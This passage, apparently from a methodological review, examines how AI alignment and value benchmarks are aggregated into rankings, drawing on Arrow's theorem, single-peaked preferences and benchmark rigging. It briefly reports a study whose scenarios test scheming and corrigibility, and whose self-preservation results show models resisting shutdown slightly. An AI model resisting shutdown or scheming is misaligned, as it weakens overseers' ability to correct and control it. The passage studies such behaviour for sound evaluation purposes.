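Didenko and colleagues' own instrument did better. Its 224 scenarios each offer two legitimate courses of action and cover versions of the World Values Survey's two axes. The researchers ranked 20 models separately for four roles, such as advising a person or judging someone else's behaviour. Rankings for different roles had an average correlation of 0.65 on the axis from obedient to emancipative values and 0.35 on the axis from sacred to secular values. Switching from English to Russian changed the rankings less, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.79 among the 11 models tested in both languages.

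The top of the ranking was steadier than the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while the Russian model T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis. Some of this stability could be an artefact of the order of the options. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify its position, and they didn't swap the order in the main test, so a model that habitually picks the second option would get a high score every time.

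Didenko and colleagues also argue that scores from different frameworks cannot go on one scale. Self-direction, one of Schwartz's values, does not correspond to any position between sacred and secular. They base this argument on what the scores mean and do not test it with data. It is plausible, and it is a reason not to add the scores together. But two frameworks could still put the models in a similar order, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height and weight have no common unit.

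### When pooled choices look like a ranking

Averaging many answers usually makes a measure more reliable. It can also produce a pattern that none of the answers had.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles adapted from Moral Foundations Theory, such as physical care, loyalty and sanctity. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of asking each question repeatedly.

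If a model ranks the principles, its choices must be *transitive*. A model that judges disloyalty worse than disrespect and disrespect worse than unfairness must also judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. In 36 of the 60 sets, all 21 choices fitted a single ranking when the model had to favour the higher principle with a probability of at least 0.5. Random choices would fit a single ranking in about one set in 416, so the models' choices had some structure. But only 8 sets passed when the required probability was 0.9, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

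The rankings were also unstable. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care worst of the seven before the swap and sixth worst after it.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. Four of the five models now had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen:

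| | Probability that A is worse than B | Probability that B is worse than C | Probability that A is worse than C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | None: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | None: B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, B, C |

Averaging over both orders of presentation is still defensible as a standard remedy for a model's bias towards one position. The pooled ranking may fairly summarize the model's overall tendencies, but it doesn't predict what the model will choose in a particular set. The similarity between the four models may also come from the stories, since human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty at every level. The researchers tested the models with reasoning turned off, so models that deliberate before answering might choose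 more consistently.

### Two traits in one framework

A value framework can hold more than one trait even if its measurements are reliable. Jiao and colleagues report how Claude's scores on the five moral foundations correlate (they call purity "sanctity"):

| | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fairness | – | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
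| Loyalty | – | – | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Authority | – | – | – | 0.70 |

Care and fairness scores correlate with each other, as do loyalty, authority and purity scores, but the correlations between the two sets are much weaker. Moral psychologists call care and fairness the *individualizing* foundations, and call the other three the *binding* foundations because those three hold groups together.

Principal component analysis can show how many traits such a table contains. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then a second that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Here, the first component captures 59% of the variation and the second another 24%, so a single "moral foundations" score would blend two traits.

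However, these correlations are for Claude alone, and Jiao and colleagues do not explain which sets of answers they correlated. A ranking depends on differences between models, and all five foundations give the same order of closeness to the human average: Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, LLaMA. Merging the foundations therefore preserves the order of these five models, but it might not for others. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano, whose order depended on the choice of population, differ by 0.35 points on care and by 1.82 on loyalty.

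### A common factor in 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) provides the best evidence that a single alignment score can measure something real. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where behaving well has a downside. In one, a user wants help with an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. A good answer points this out and maintains the criticism when the user replies that Uber lost money too, and then cites experience with a well-known start-up programme.

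The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attacks, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, using criteria written for that scenario.

Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95% were positive. The first principal component captured 60.2% of the variation, equivalent to 22 of the 37 behaviours, and the second captured only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would reach the equivalent of 5.3 behaviours only one time in twenty. There is no sign of a large second trait like the one in Claude's moral foundations.

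A composite that estimates a hidden trait needs this result. If it holds, moderate changes to the weights should have little effect on the broad order, and a model's composite score should help predict its behaviour in untested scenarios. Petrova and Burden suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours might then be enough to estimate a model's general alignment.

They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha measures how well a set of scores hangs together, with 1 as the maximum, but it rises with the number of scores. For *k* scores with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly:

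alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises with the number of scores, even if their average correlation stays the same. Four scores with an average correlation of 0.54 would have an alpha of only 0.82, while 37 scores with an average correlation of 0.2 would have an alpha of 0.90. The principal components are therefore better evidence of a single trait than alpha is.

Even a strong common factor doesn't determine every model's rank. Petrova and Burden's leaderboard orders models by the share of scenarios they pass with a score of 4 or 5, which puts Grok 4.1 eighth. Ordering by mean score would put it eleventh. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is first and Mistral Large 3 is last by both measures.

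The common factor may also come partly from the grading method. One language model graded all 37 behaviours, and Desai and colleagues found that this kind of grading makes benchmarks correlate. When Petrova and Burden checked their judge against people on 50 conversations, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human rating. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also largely agreed with it on a larger sample. But the people and the judge rarely picked out the same failures, with an agreement of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge's scores reflected its general impression of a conversation, separate behaviours would seem more closely related than they are.

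The common factor also depends on the choice of behaviours. The 37 tested don't include over-refusal, which moved in the opposite direction to refusal in the larger set of benchmarks, so adding it would probably weaken the factor. The scenarios also test conduct against written criteria, so they provide no evidence that closeness to the World Values Survey and closeness to human moral foundations reflect one trait.

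### Whether capability explains the factor

More capable models may do better in these scenarios simply because they notice more, such as when requests slowly escalate from password advice to breaking into someone's account. A buyer would then learn little more from the composite score than from an ordinary capability test.

For 19 of the models, Petrova and Burden compared the common factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72, so capability statistically accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor (0.72² = 0.52). This estimate is rough because the sample is so small. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.39 to 0.88, which corresponds to 16% to 78% of the variance.

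If the central estimate is right, and capability affects the behaviours only through the common factor, removing the effect of capability would lower their average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36. That would be a weaker but not negligible basis for a composite.

The scores may also partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) ran a standard factor analysis on capability benchmarks and found a dominant factor that seemed to be a stand-in for size. The factor disappeared when size was included in the statistical model. Petrova and Burden did not repeat their analysis controlling for size or capability, but their scores suggest that size explains only part of the differences between models. Among the four Qwen3 models, which range from 14 to 235 billion parameters, the larger ones scored higher. But Mistral Large 3 scored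 below Mistral Small 3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters scored 3.82, against 3.45 for a Llama model with 405 billion.

Capability could also correlate with alignment because the companies with the most capable models may spend the most on safety training. In that case, more capable models would actually be better aligned, and the scenarios would not just be testing capability. Comparing models of equal capability but different safety training would help to separate these explanations.

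Self-preservation, which covers how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown, was the one behaviour that did not follow the others. Its correlation with the common factor was −0.11. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But their scoring guide gives a model 5 for supporting a kill switch and 1 for arguing against it, so a negative correlation would mean that models that did well elsewhere were very slightly worse at accepting shutdown. A correlation this small among 24 models is also hard to distinguish from none. An evaluator who wants to estimate the common trait would give self-preservation almost no weight, but one who worries about losing control of AI systems would include it as a separate part of a bundle, since the other scores do not predict it.

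## Combining rankings alone: Arrow's theorem

An evaluator who doubts that different frameworks' scores belong on one scale can keep only the order in which each framework ranks the models. The problem then resembles an election, with frameworks as voters and models as candidates. This removes the need for a common unit, but it also discards the margins between models. In the five-model table, DeepSeek's 0.7-point lead over Gemini on dilemmas would count as much as Claude's 4.9-point lead over GPT-4o on consistency.

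Social choice theory studies how to turn many rankings into one. The most obvious rule is pairwise majority, which places one model above another if more frameworks rank it higher than lower. With two models, the worst outcome is a tie, but with three or more, the pairwise results can contradict each other.

### A majority cycle

Suppose that three frameworks rank three models as follows (the rankings are invented):

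| Framework | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | A | B | C |
| Moral Foundations Theory | B | C | A |
| Aristotle's virtues | C | A | B |

Two of the three frameworks rank A above B (all except Moral Foundations Theory), and two rank B above C (all except Aristotle's virtues). A should therefore rank above C, but two frameworks rank C above A. Whichever model the evaluator puts first, two of the three frameworks rank another model above it.

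The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Each ranking is coherent, and the contradiction appears only when the evaluator combines them. Three frameworks can rank three models in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so random rankings would produce a cycle one time in 18.

Pairwise majority can't produce a cycle in the five-model table, because a cycle requires at least three different rankings and the four measures give only two. Claude and GPT-4o tie for first, DeepSeek and Gemini tie for third, and LLaMA comes last.

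### Arrow's conditions

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. No rule that combines rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of modest conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated the theorem for benchmarks, with tasks as the voters. For value frameworks, the conditions are:

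- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. The evaluator can't assume in advance that the World Values Survey and Moral Foundations Theory will roughly agree.
- Social ordering: the result must be a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- Pareto: if every framework ranks Claude above LLaMA, the final ranking must do so too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the final order of Claude and GPT-4o must depend only on how each framework orders those two. It must not matter where Gemini ranks, or whether anyone tested Gemini at all.
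- Non-dictatorship: no single framework may settle the order of every pair regardless of the others.

An evaluator who believes that one framework is correct might accept a dictator, but would then have no reason to combine that framework with others. The independence condition is easier to dispute. If ten models fall between Claude and GPT-4o on one measure and none on another, the first gap is probably larger, and a rule that ignores the ten models discards that information. But a hospital that has chosen Claude over GPT-4o would be surprised if the release of a third model, which it never considered, reversed their order.

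### Why the conditions clash

A group of frameworks is *decisive* if the final ranking places one model above another whenever every framework in the group does, regardless of how the other frameworks rank them. The Pareto condition makes the group of all frameworks decisive. Arrow's proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, until only one framework is left.

Take the rankings in the cycle above, and suppose that the World Values Survey and Aristotle's virtues together are decisive, as any two of three frameworks are under majority rule. Both place A above B, so the final ranking does too. C can then go in one of two places:

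- C ranks below A. Only the World Values Survey has A above C, so it has prevailed against both other frameworks.
- C ranks level with A or higher, and therefore above B. Only Aristotle's virtues have C above B, so they have prevailed against both other frameworks.

Either way, the combined ranking agrees with one framework on one pair of models while all the other frameworks disagree. By independence, the same result holds whenever the frameworks split that way on that pair, wherever they rank the third model.

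The remaining step extends this power to other pairs. Suppose the World Values Survey prevails on A over C. Let it rank the models A, C, B, and let the other two frameworks put C above both A and B. The final ranking has A above C because the World Values Survey prevails on that pair, and C above B because all three frameworks agree, so it must have A above B. We assumed nothing about how the other two frameworks order A and B. By independence, the final ranking therefore puts A above B whenever the World Values Survey does, whatever the other rankings are. Repeating this step covers every pair and makes the World Values Survey a dictator. With more frameworks, the same splitting works on larger groups.

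The proof needs universal domain because it must be able to use these awkward rankings. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible table, but a particular table may cause no difficulty, as with the five-model table. If an evaluator has good reason to expect only certain patterns of rankings, the proof may not hold.

The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use the scores themselves. A plain mean can meet all the other conditions if a point on one measure is comparable with a point on another.

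### How a fourth model breaks a tie

Many benchmarks that use only rankings order models by *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. Win rate always gives a complete ranking, so it avoids cycles, but it violates independence. Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks and three models, to which they add a fourth:

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with model 4 |
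|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 is added, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, for 10 wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, also for 10 wins. Zhang and Hardt divide each model's wins by the number of models times the number of tasks, so models 1 and 2 each have a win rate of 10/27, and model 3 has 7/27.

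Model 2 then beats the newcomer on all nine tasks, so the newcomer is not a serious candidate for first place. Model 1 beats the newcomer on only six, and model 2 now leads model 1 by 19/36 to 16/36. The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but its rankings give 16/36, which leaves the order unchanged. Models 1 and 2 are still in the same order on every task, with model 1 ahead on six of the nine. The rankings behind the original tie also contained a cycle, in which model 1 beats model 2 by 6 to 3, model 2 beats model 3 by 7 to 2, and model 3 beats model 1 by 5 to 4.

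The same thing can happen at the top of the five-model table, where Claude and GPT-4o each win 14 of their 16 comparisons. Suppose a sixth model scores 90 on consistency and 80 on everything else. It loses to Claude on all four measures but beats GPT-4o on consistency, so Claude leads by 18 wins to 17. If the sixth model instead scored 91.5 on reasoning and 80 elsewhere, GPT-4o would lead by 18 to 17. In both cases, adding a model with a plain mean below 83 breaks the tie between Claude and GPT-4o.

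### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore defined two quantities and computed them for existing benchmarks.

*Diversity* measures how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. It is 1 minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard measure of agreement between several rankings. With *n* tasks and *m* models, the calculation adds up each model's ranks over all tasks, takes the squared distance of each total from the average total, and sums these into *S*:

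diversity = 1 − 12 × S / (n² × (m³ − m))

The diversity is 0 if all tasks give the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the five-model table, the rank totals are 6 each for Claude and GPT-4o, 14 each for DeepSeek and Gemini, and 20 for LLaMA. The average is 12, so *S* is 36 + 36 + 4 + 4 + 64 = 144, and the diversity is 1 − 1728/1920 = 0.10.

*Sensitivity* measures how far the final ranking can move after changes that don't reorder the models on any task. For benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced a share of each task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without reordering them. An algorithm searched for the share for each task that together changed the final ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, the algorithm started with the top fifth of the models and searched for the lower-ranked models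 that would change their order most when added.

Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across the benchmarks that average scores. The contrast is clearest between OpenLLM, a leaderboard that mixes common sense, mathematics and science questions, and GLUE, which consists mainly of similar sentence-classification tasks.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that change order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
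|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

On OpenLLM, one of the top 100 models can move about 85 places. On GLUE, one of the 87 models can move about 62 places, even though few pairs change order. If sensitivity is measured by the largest move instead of the share of reversed pairs, its correlation with diversity falls to 0.77.

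These figures describe a worst case. The algorithm could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, and sometimes slightly more, which nearly removes the task from the average. Zhang and Hardt call such changes irrelevant because the models keep their order on each task, but an evaluator who thinks consistency is essential to alignment would not consider it trivial to nearly remove it. When the algorithm could randomise at most half of each task's answers, 13% of pairs on OpenLLM changed order and the largest move was 45%. The sample is also small, with seven real benchmarks and some artificial ones at the extremes.

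For the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the correlations were weaker, at 0.61 for reversed pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. Missing scores, which the researchers had to estimate, may explain part of the difference. In more than half of these benchmarks, adding lower-ranked models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the top group.

An evaluator who wants to cover many sides of human values should therefore expect a less stable ranking. Dropping the measures that disagree would make it more stable, but so would using a hundred copies of one measure. Zhang and Hardt's artificial "Constant" benchmark is built that way and is perfectly stable.

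### Cycles and flips in real data

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both failures in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. The data show how measures with different purposes combine, although the models are old and HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

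On formal logic, three models formed a cycle:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Cycles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects.

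That number makes cycles look more common than they are. A subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, so each subject had roughly 30,000 chances to count. In a separate test with 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics, pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes.

To test for flips, they took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and added one more model. (Ordering by average rank gives the same result as win rate when no scores tie.) In 44 of the 57 subjects, an addition reversed the order of at least two of the original models. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was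 faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude fell one place on time while GPT-3.5 kept its place.

### Rankings with a single peak

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a condition that rules out cycles, which is that the voters' rankings are *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. The usual example is political parties on a scale from left to right. A centrist may rank either neighbour second, but no voter ranks the far left first, the far right second and the centre last.

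If the rankings are single-peaked, majorities can't form a cycle. Of any three models on the line, the middle one can't come last of the three in any framework's ranking, but a cycle requires each of them to come last in at least one. To see why, suppose majorities of the frameworks rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Any two majorities share at least one framework, so some framework belongs to both of the first two and ranks the models A, B, C, with C last. In the same way, some framework ranks A last and another ranks B last.

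By Black's theorem, pairwise majority then gives a complete ranking when the number of voters is odd. Pairwise majority also satisfies Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the rule no longer has to handle every possible combination of rankings.

The metrics can still disagree about the best model. On questions about human ageing, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the shortest output. The rankings fit a line with the June version in the middle, and that version beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

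Gordienko and colleagues tested every possible line for each combination of models and metrics. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. When the only metrics were different ways of counting correct answers, the share was 99%, as expected, since these metrics differ only in details such as whether they allow extra text around the answer. When the metrics included time or length, the share fell to 33%. The overall share dropped from 41% to 30% when the researchers broke ties at random.

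Single-peaked rankings are also much easier to find by luck when there are few models. For sets of three metrics, the comparison is:

| Number of models | Single-peaked in HELM MMLU | Single-peaked if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% |

Real metrics thus have far more structure than chance would produce, but with nine models most combinations still fail the test.

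Pairwise majority voting can give a coherent ranking even when the data fail the tests for conditions that guarantee one. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for comparing simpler machine-learning methods, no dataset had single-peaked rankings and only four met another of these conditions. Majority voting still gave a coherent ranking on 40 of the datasets. On another 21, the full ranking contained a contradiction, but one method beat all the others.

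Two near-identical measures can also make pairwise majority coherent by outvoting a third. Pairwise majority was coherent in 99.9% of cases with two accuracy metrics and one for time or length, compared with 80.8% with one accuracy metric and two for time or length. Non-dictatorship still formally holds because neither accuracy metric could win alone. But an evaluator who derives several value frameworks from the same answers may be counting the same choices more than once. *DailyDilemmas* derives five this way.

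### Whether value frameworks share a line

The four measures in the five-model table are single-peaked when the models are ordered LLaMA, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini. Foundation alignment and consistency peak at Claude, and reasoning and dilemmas peak at GPT-4o. But the measures give only two distinct rankings of five models, which is weak evidence, and the order has no obvious meaning.

Rankings are certain to be single-peaked if every target is a point on the same axis and every alignment score measures closeness to its target. Each ranking then peaks at the model nearest its target. Rankings based on three countries at different points between traditional and secular-rational values would therefore never produce a cycle on that axis alone. Even opposed measures can be single-peaked on the same axis. A refusal benchmark might rank the most cautious model first, an over-refusal benchmark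 the most permissive one, and a measure of balanced judgement one somewhere in between.

A second axis removes the guarantee. The World Values Survey's map has two, so suppose that model A lies at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 4), and that an evaluator uses three invented countries as targets:

| Target | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country at (1, 0) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | A, B, C |
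| Country at (4, 3) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | B, C, A |
| Country at (1, 3) | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 | C, A, B |

These are the rankings from the first cycle. A single framework that measures closeness consistently can therefore produce a cycle when the evaluator asks only three populations.

It is unclear which case is closer to reality. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours shared a strong common factor, so single-peaked or nearly identical rankings are plausible for tests of conduct. The moral foundations look less promising, because care and fairness vary separately from loyalty, authority and purity. Even two surveys on similar subjects can disagree. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared groupings based on several small, older models' moral scores with groupings in survey data. Qwen matched the World Values Survey clearly better than the other models did, but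 it matched the Pew survey relatively poorly, behind GPT-2 Large and OPT-125. Two surveys can't produce a cycle by themselves, but adding a third could.

To test whether the rankings are single-peaked, researchers would need to score the same models under at least three frameworks, preferably an odd number to avoid ties. They would have to fix the targets beforehand and collect separate answers for each framework. The rankings aren't single-peaked if, in any set of three models, each model comes last among the three under some framework.

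Passing the test is also stronger evidence when the frameworks rank more models. Three frameworks that ranked five models at random would pass about one time in nine, so one pass would prove little. With nine models, they would pass about one time in 26,000, so a single table that passed could be persuasive.

The researchers should also check whether the result holds for a different sample of questions. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length. In cases where the original ranking was coherent, the winning model stayed the same in 87% of samples and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

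### Training aimed at the benchmark

The rankings discussed so far are of models that nobody tuned to the test. But a developer can train a model on a benchmark's questions, and gains more from doing so under some aggregation rules than under others.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of bribery. A developer who trains on some tasks to move a model up their rankings is like a briber who pays some voters to move a favoured candidate up their ballots. The researchers assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on it, leaves the other tasks unchanged and doesn't affect rival models. They calculated the fewest tasks each model would need to train on to finish first or tie for first. The table gives the median of this number across all models for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which a public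 leaderboard had tested 4,507 models.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the mean, a developer can focus on the tasks with the most room for improvement, and a jump from 30 to 100 on one task makes up for small deficits on many others. Win rate ignores the size of the jump. The leading models already beat most rivals on most tasks, so a challenger has to overtake them on nearly every task. Under pairwise majority, coming first on half the tasks is always enough to at least tie with every rival.

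The researchers also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks under win rate is NP-hard, so no method can solve every large case quickly unless P = NP. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since ordinary software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

The medians mostly describe models that start far from the top, but those most likely to cheat are already close to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough for 0.98% of models to reach the top under the mean, 0.49% under win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Win rate therefore loses its advantage over pairwise majority among the models closest to the top.

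An earlier study of HELM, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), had called win rate "unreliable and gameable". Both findings can hold, because a company that can't easily raise its model's rank through training might still release weak models that push a rival down the ranking, as the invented sixth model did. HELM first used win rate because its metrics had different scales. For its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard it switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depended on which models were included. By Gordienko and colleagues' measure, that change made the ranking easier to manipulate through training.

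A ranking with only a few measures is even easier to game. In the five-model table, a perfect score on reasoning alone would raise GPT-4o's mean to 91.9 and put it ahead of Claude. To pass Claude, DeepSeek or Gemini would need perfect scores on two measures, and LLaMA on three. A developer could target foundation alignment especially easily, because a model gets full marks for reproducing average human ratings on a published questionnaire, however it behaves elsewhere.

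## Comparing scores across frameworks

The plain mean puts Claude 0.85 points ahead of GPT-4o in the five-model table. Claude leads by 1.5 points on foundation alignment and 4.9 on consistency, and trails by 1.5 on both reasoning and dilemmas. The mean gives a point on each measure equal weight. If a point of consistency counted for less than about 0.31 points on the other measures, GPT-4o would come first. Evaluators can therefore use scores to avoid Arrow's theorem only if they can compare a gain on one framework with a gain on another.

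Welsch gives an example of how averaging can mislead in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution in the Netherlands fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, which looks like an improvement. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth the size, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, call a statement meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. By that test, "pollution fell" is not meaningful when it is based on this mean.

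The four measures in the five-model table all run from 0 to 100, but a point does not represent the same size of difference on each. Jiao and colleagues divide rating gaps by 5, but where the human mean is 2.5, they could have divided by 2.5, the largest gap possible there. If every human mean were 2.5, dividing by 2.5 would increase Claude's lead over GPT-4o on foundation alignment from 1.5 to 3 points with the same answers.

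### Scale types

How far evaluators can rescale a measure without changing its meaning depends on its scale type. The philosophers Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, work with three:

| Scale type | Permitted rescaling | What keeps its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that preserves the order | Which score is higher | Finishing places in a race |
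| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | Also how one difference compares with another | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Also how many times larger one score is | Mass in kilograms or pounds |

Questionnaire answers appear ordinal at first. Kirgis offered models five labels, "not at all wrong", "not too wrong", "somewhat wrong", "very wrong" and "extremely wrong", coded from 0 to 4. Kirgis then summed the codes, weighting each by the probability that the model assigned to it. This treats the labels as equally spaced, which would make the scale interval.

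Suppose one model calls three scenes "somewhat wrong", while another calls two "not too wrong" and one "very wrong". If these labels are coded 2, 1 and 3 respectively, the models' means are 2 and 1.67. The order reverses only if "very wrong" should be coded above 4, which would make the step up from "somewhat wrong" more than twice the size of the steps below it, a large departure from equal spacing. Assuming equal spacing is therefore probably harmless when models' scores are far apart, but it is hard to rely on when they differ by a few hundredths.

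Averaging answers to questions with different scales requires a further assumption about how the scales compare. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports that some World Values Survey questions have two options, while others run from 1 to 4 or from 1 to 10. If an evaluator rescales all the answers to the same range, one step on a four-point question counts three times as much as one step on a ten-point question.

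A choice frequency is easier to interpret as a record of behaviour. If a model sides with loyalty in 60% of dilemmas, that figure can't be rescaled. Hedden and Nebel call this an absolute scale. As a measure of how much the model values loyalty, though, the percentage may only be ordinal. If the dilemmas mostly set loyalty against something trivial, a model strongly attached to loyalty and one moderately attached to it could both score about 95%. Harder dilemmas could widen the gap between the two models without changing their order.

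A judge's rating from 1 to 5 is also ordinal unless the judge has a reason to space the grades evenly. Taking a mean rating assumes equal steps between grades, while a pass rate, like the one used for Petrova and Burden's leaderboard, requires only the order of the grades and a cut-off.

### What each assumption permits

Even two good interval scales may have no common unit. Whether scores from different measures are comparable is a separate question from what type of scale each one has. Economists have studied the combinations for a related problem, in which the scores are people's levels of well-being and the aim is to rank outcomes for society. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, survey the main theorems. With measures in place of people and models in place of outcomes, the possibilities are:

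| What evaluators can compare | Example from the five-model table | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each measure | Claude is more consistent than GPT-4o | One measure decides everything |
| Differences on each measure, but not across measures | Claude's lead over GPT-4o on consistency is seven times GPT-4o's lead over Gemini | One measure decides everything |
| Differences across measures | Claude's lead on consistency is larger than its deficit on reasoning | Weighted sums |
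| Levels across measures, but not differences | Claude's dilemma score is its lowest | The worst score decides, or the best, or another fixed position |
| Ratios on each measure, but not across measures, with all scores above zero | Claude scores 1.7% more than GPT-4o on foundation alignment | Weighted products |

These results assume that a model with higher scores on every measure ranks higher, that tiny changes in scores don't cause sudden jumps, and that the order of two models depends only on their own scores. The row about levels also assumes that the rule treats all measures alike.

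Arrow's problem remains in the second row, even though interval scales carry more information than rankings, because the extra information disappears when only two models are compared. Claude and GPT-4o score 92.5 and 87.6 on consistency. An evaluator can stretch and shift the scale to turn these scores into 51 and 50, or into 1,000 and 0, and both versions are equally legitimate, so the rule can't use the size of the gap. It could use Gemini's score as a yardstick for the gap, but then the order of Claude and GPT-4o would depend on which other models the evaluator had tested. Many normalisation methods use such a yardstick as a substitute for comparability.

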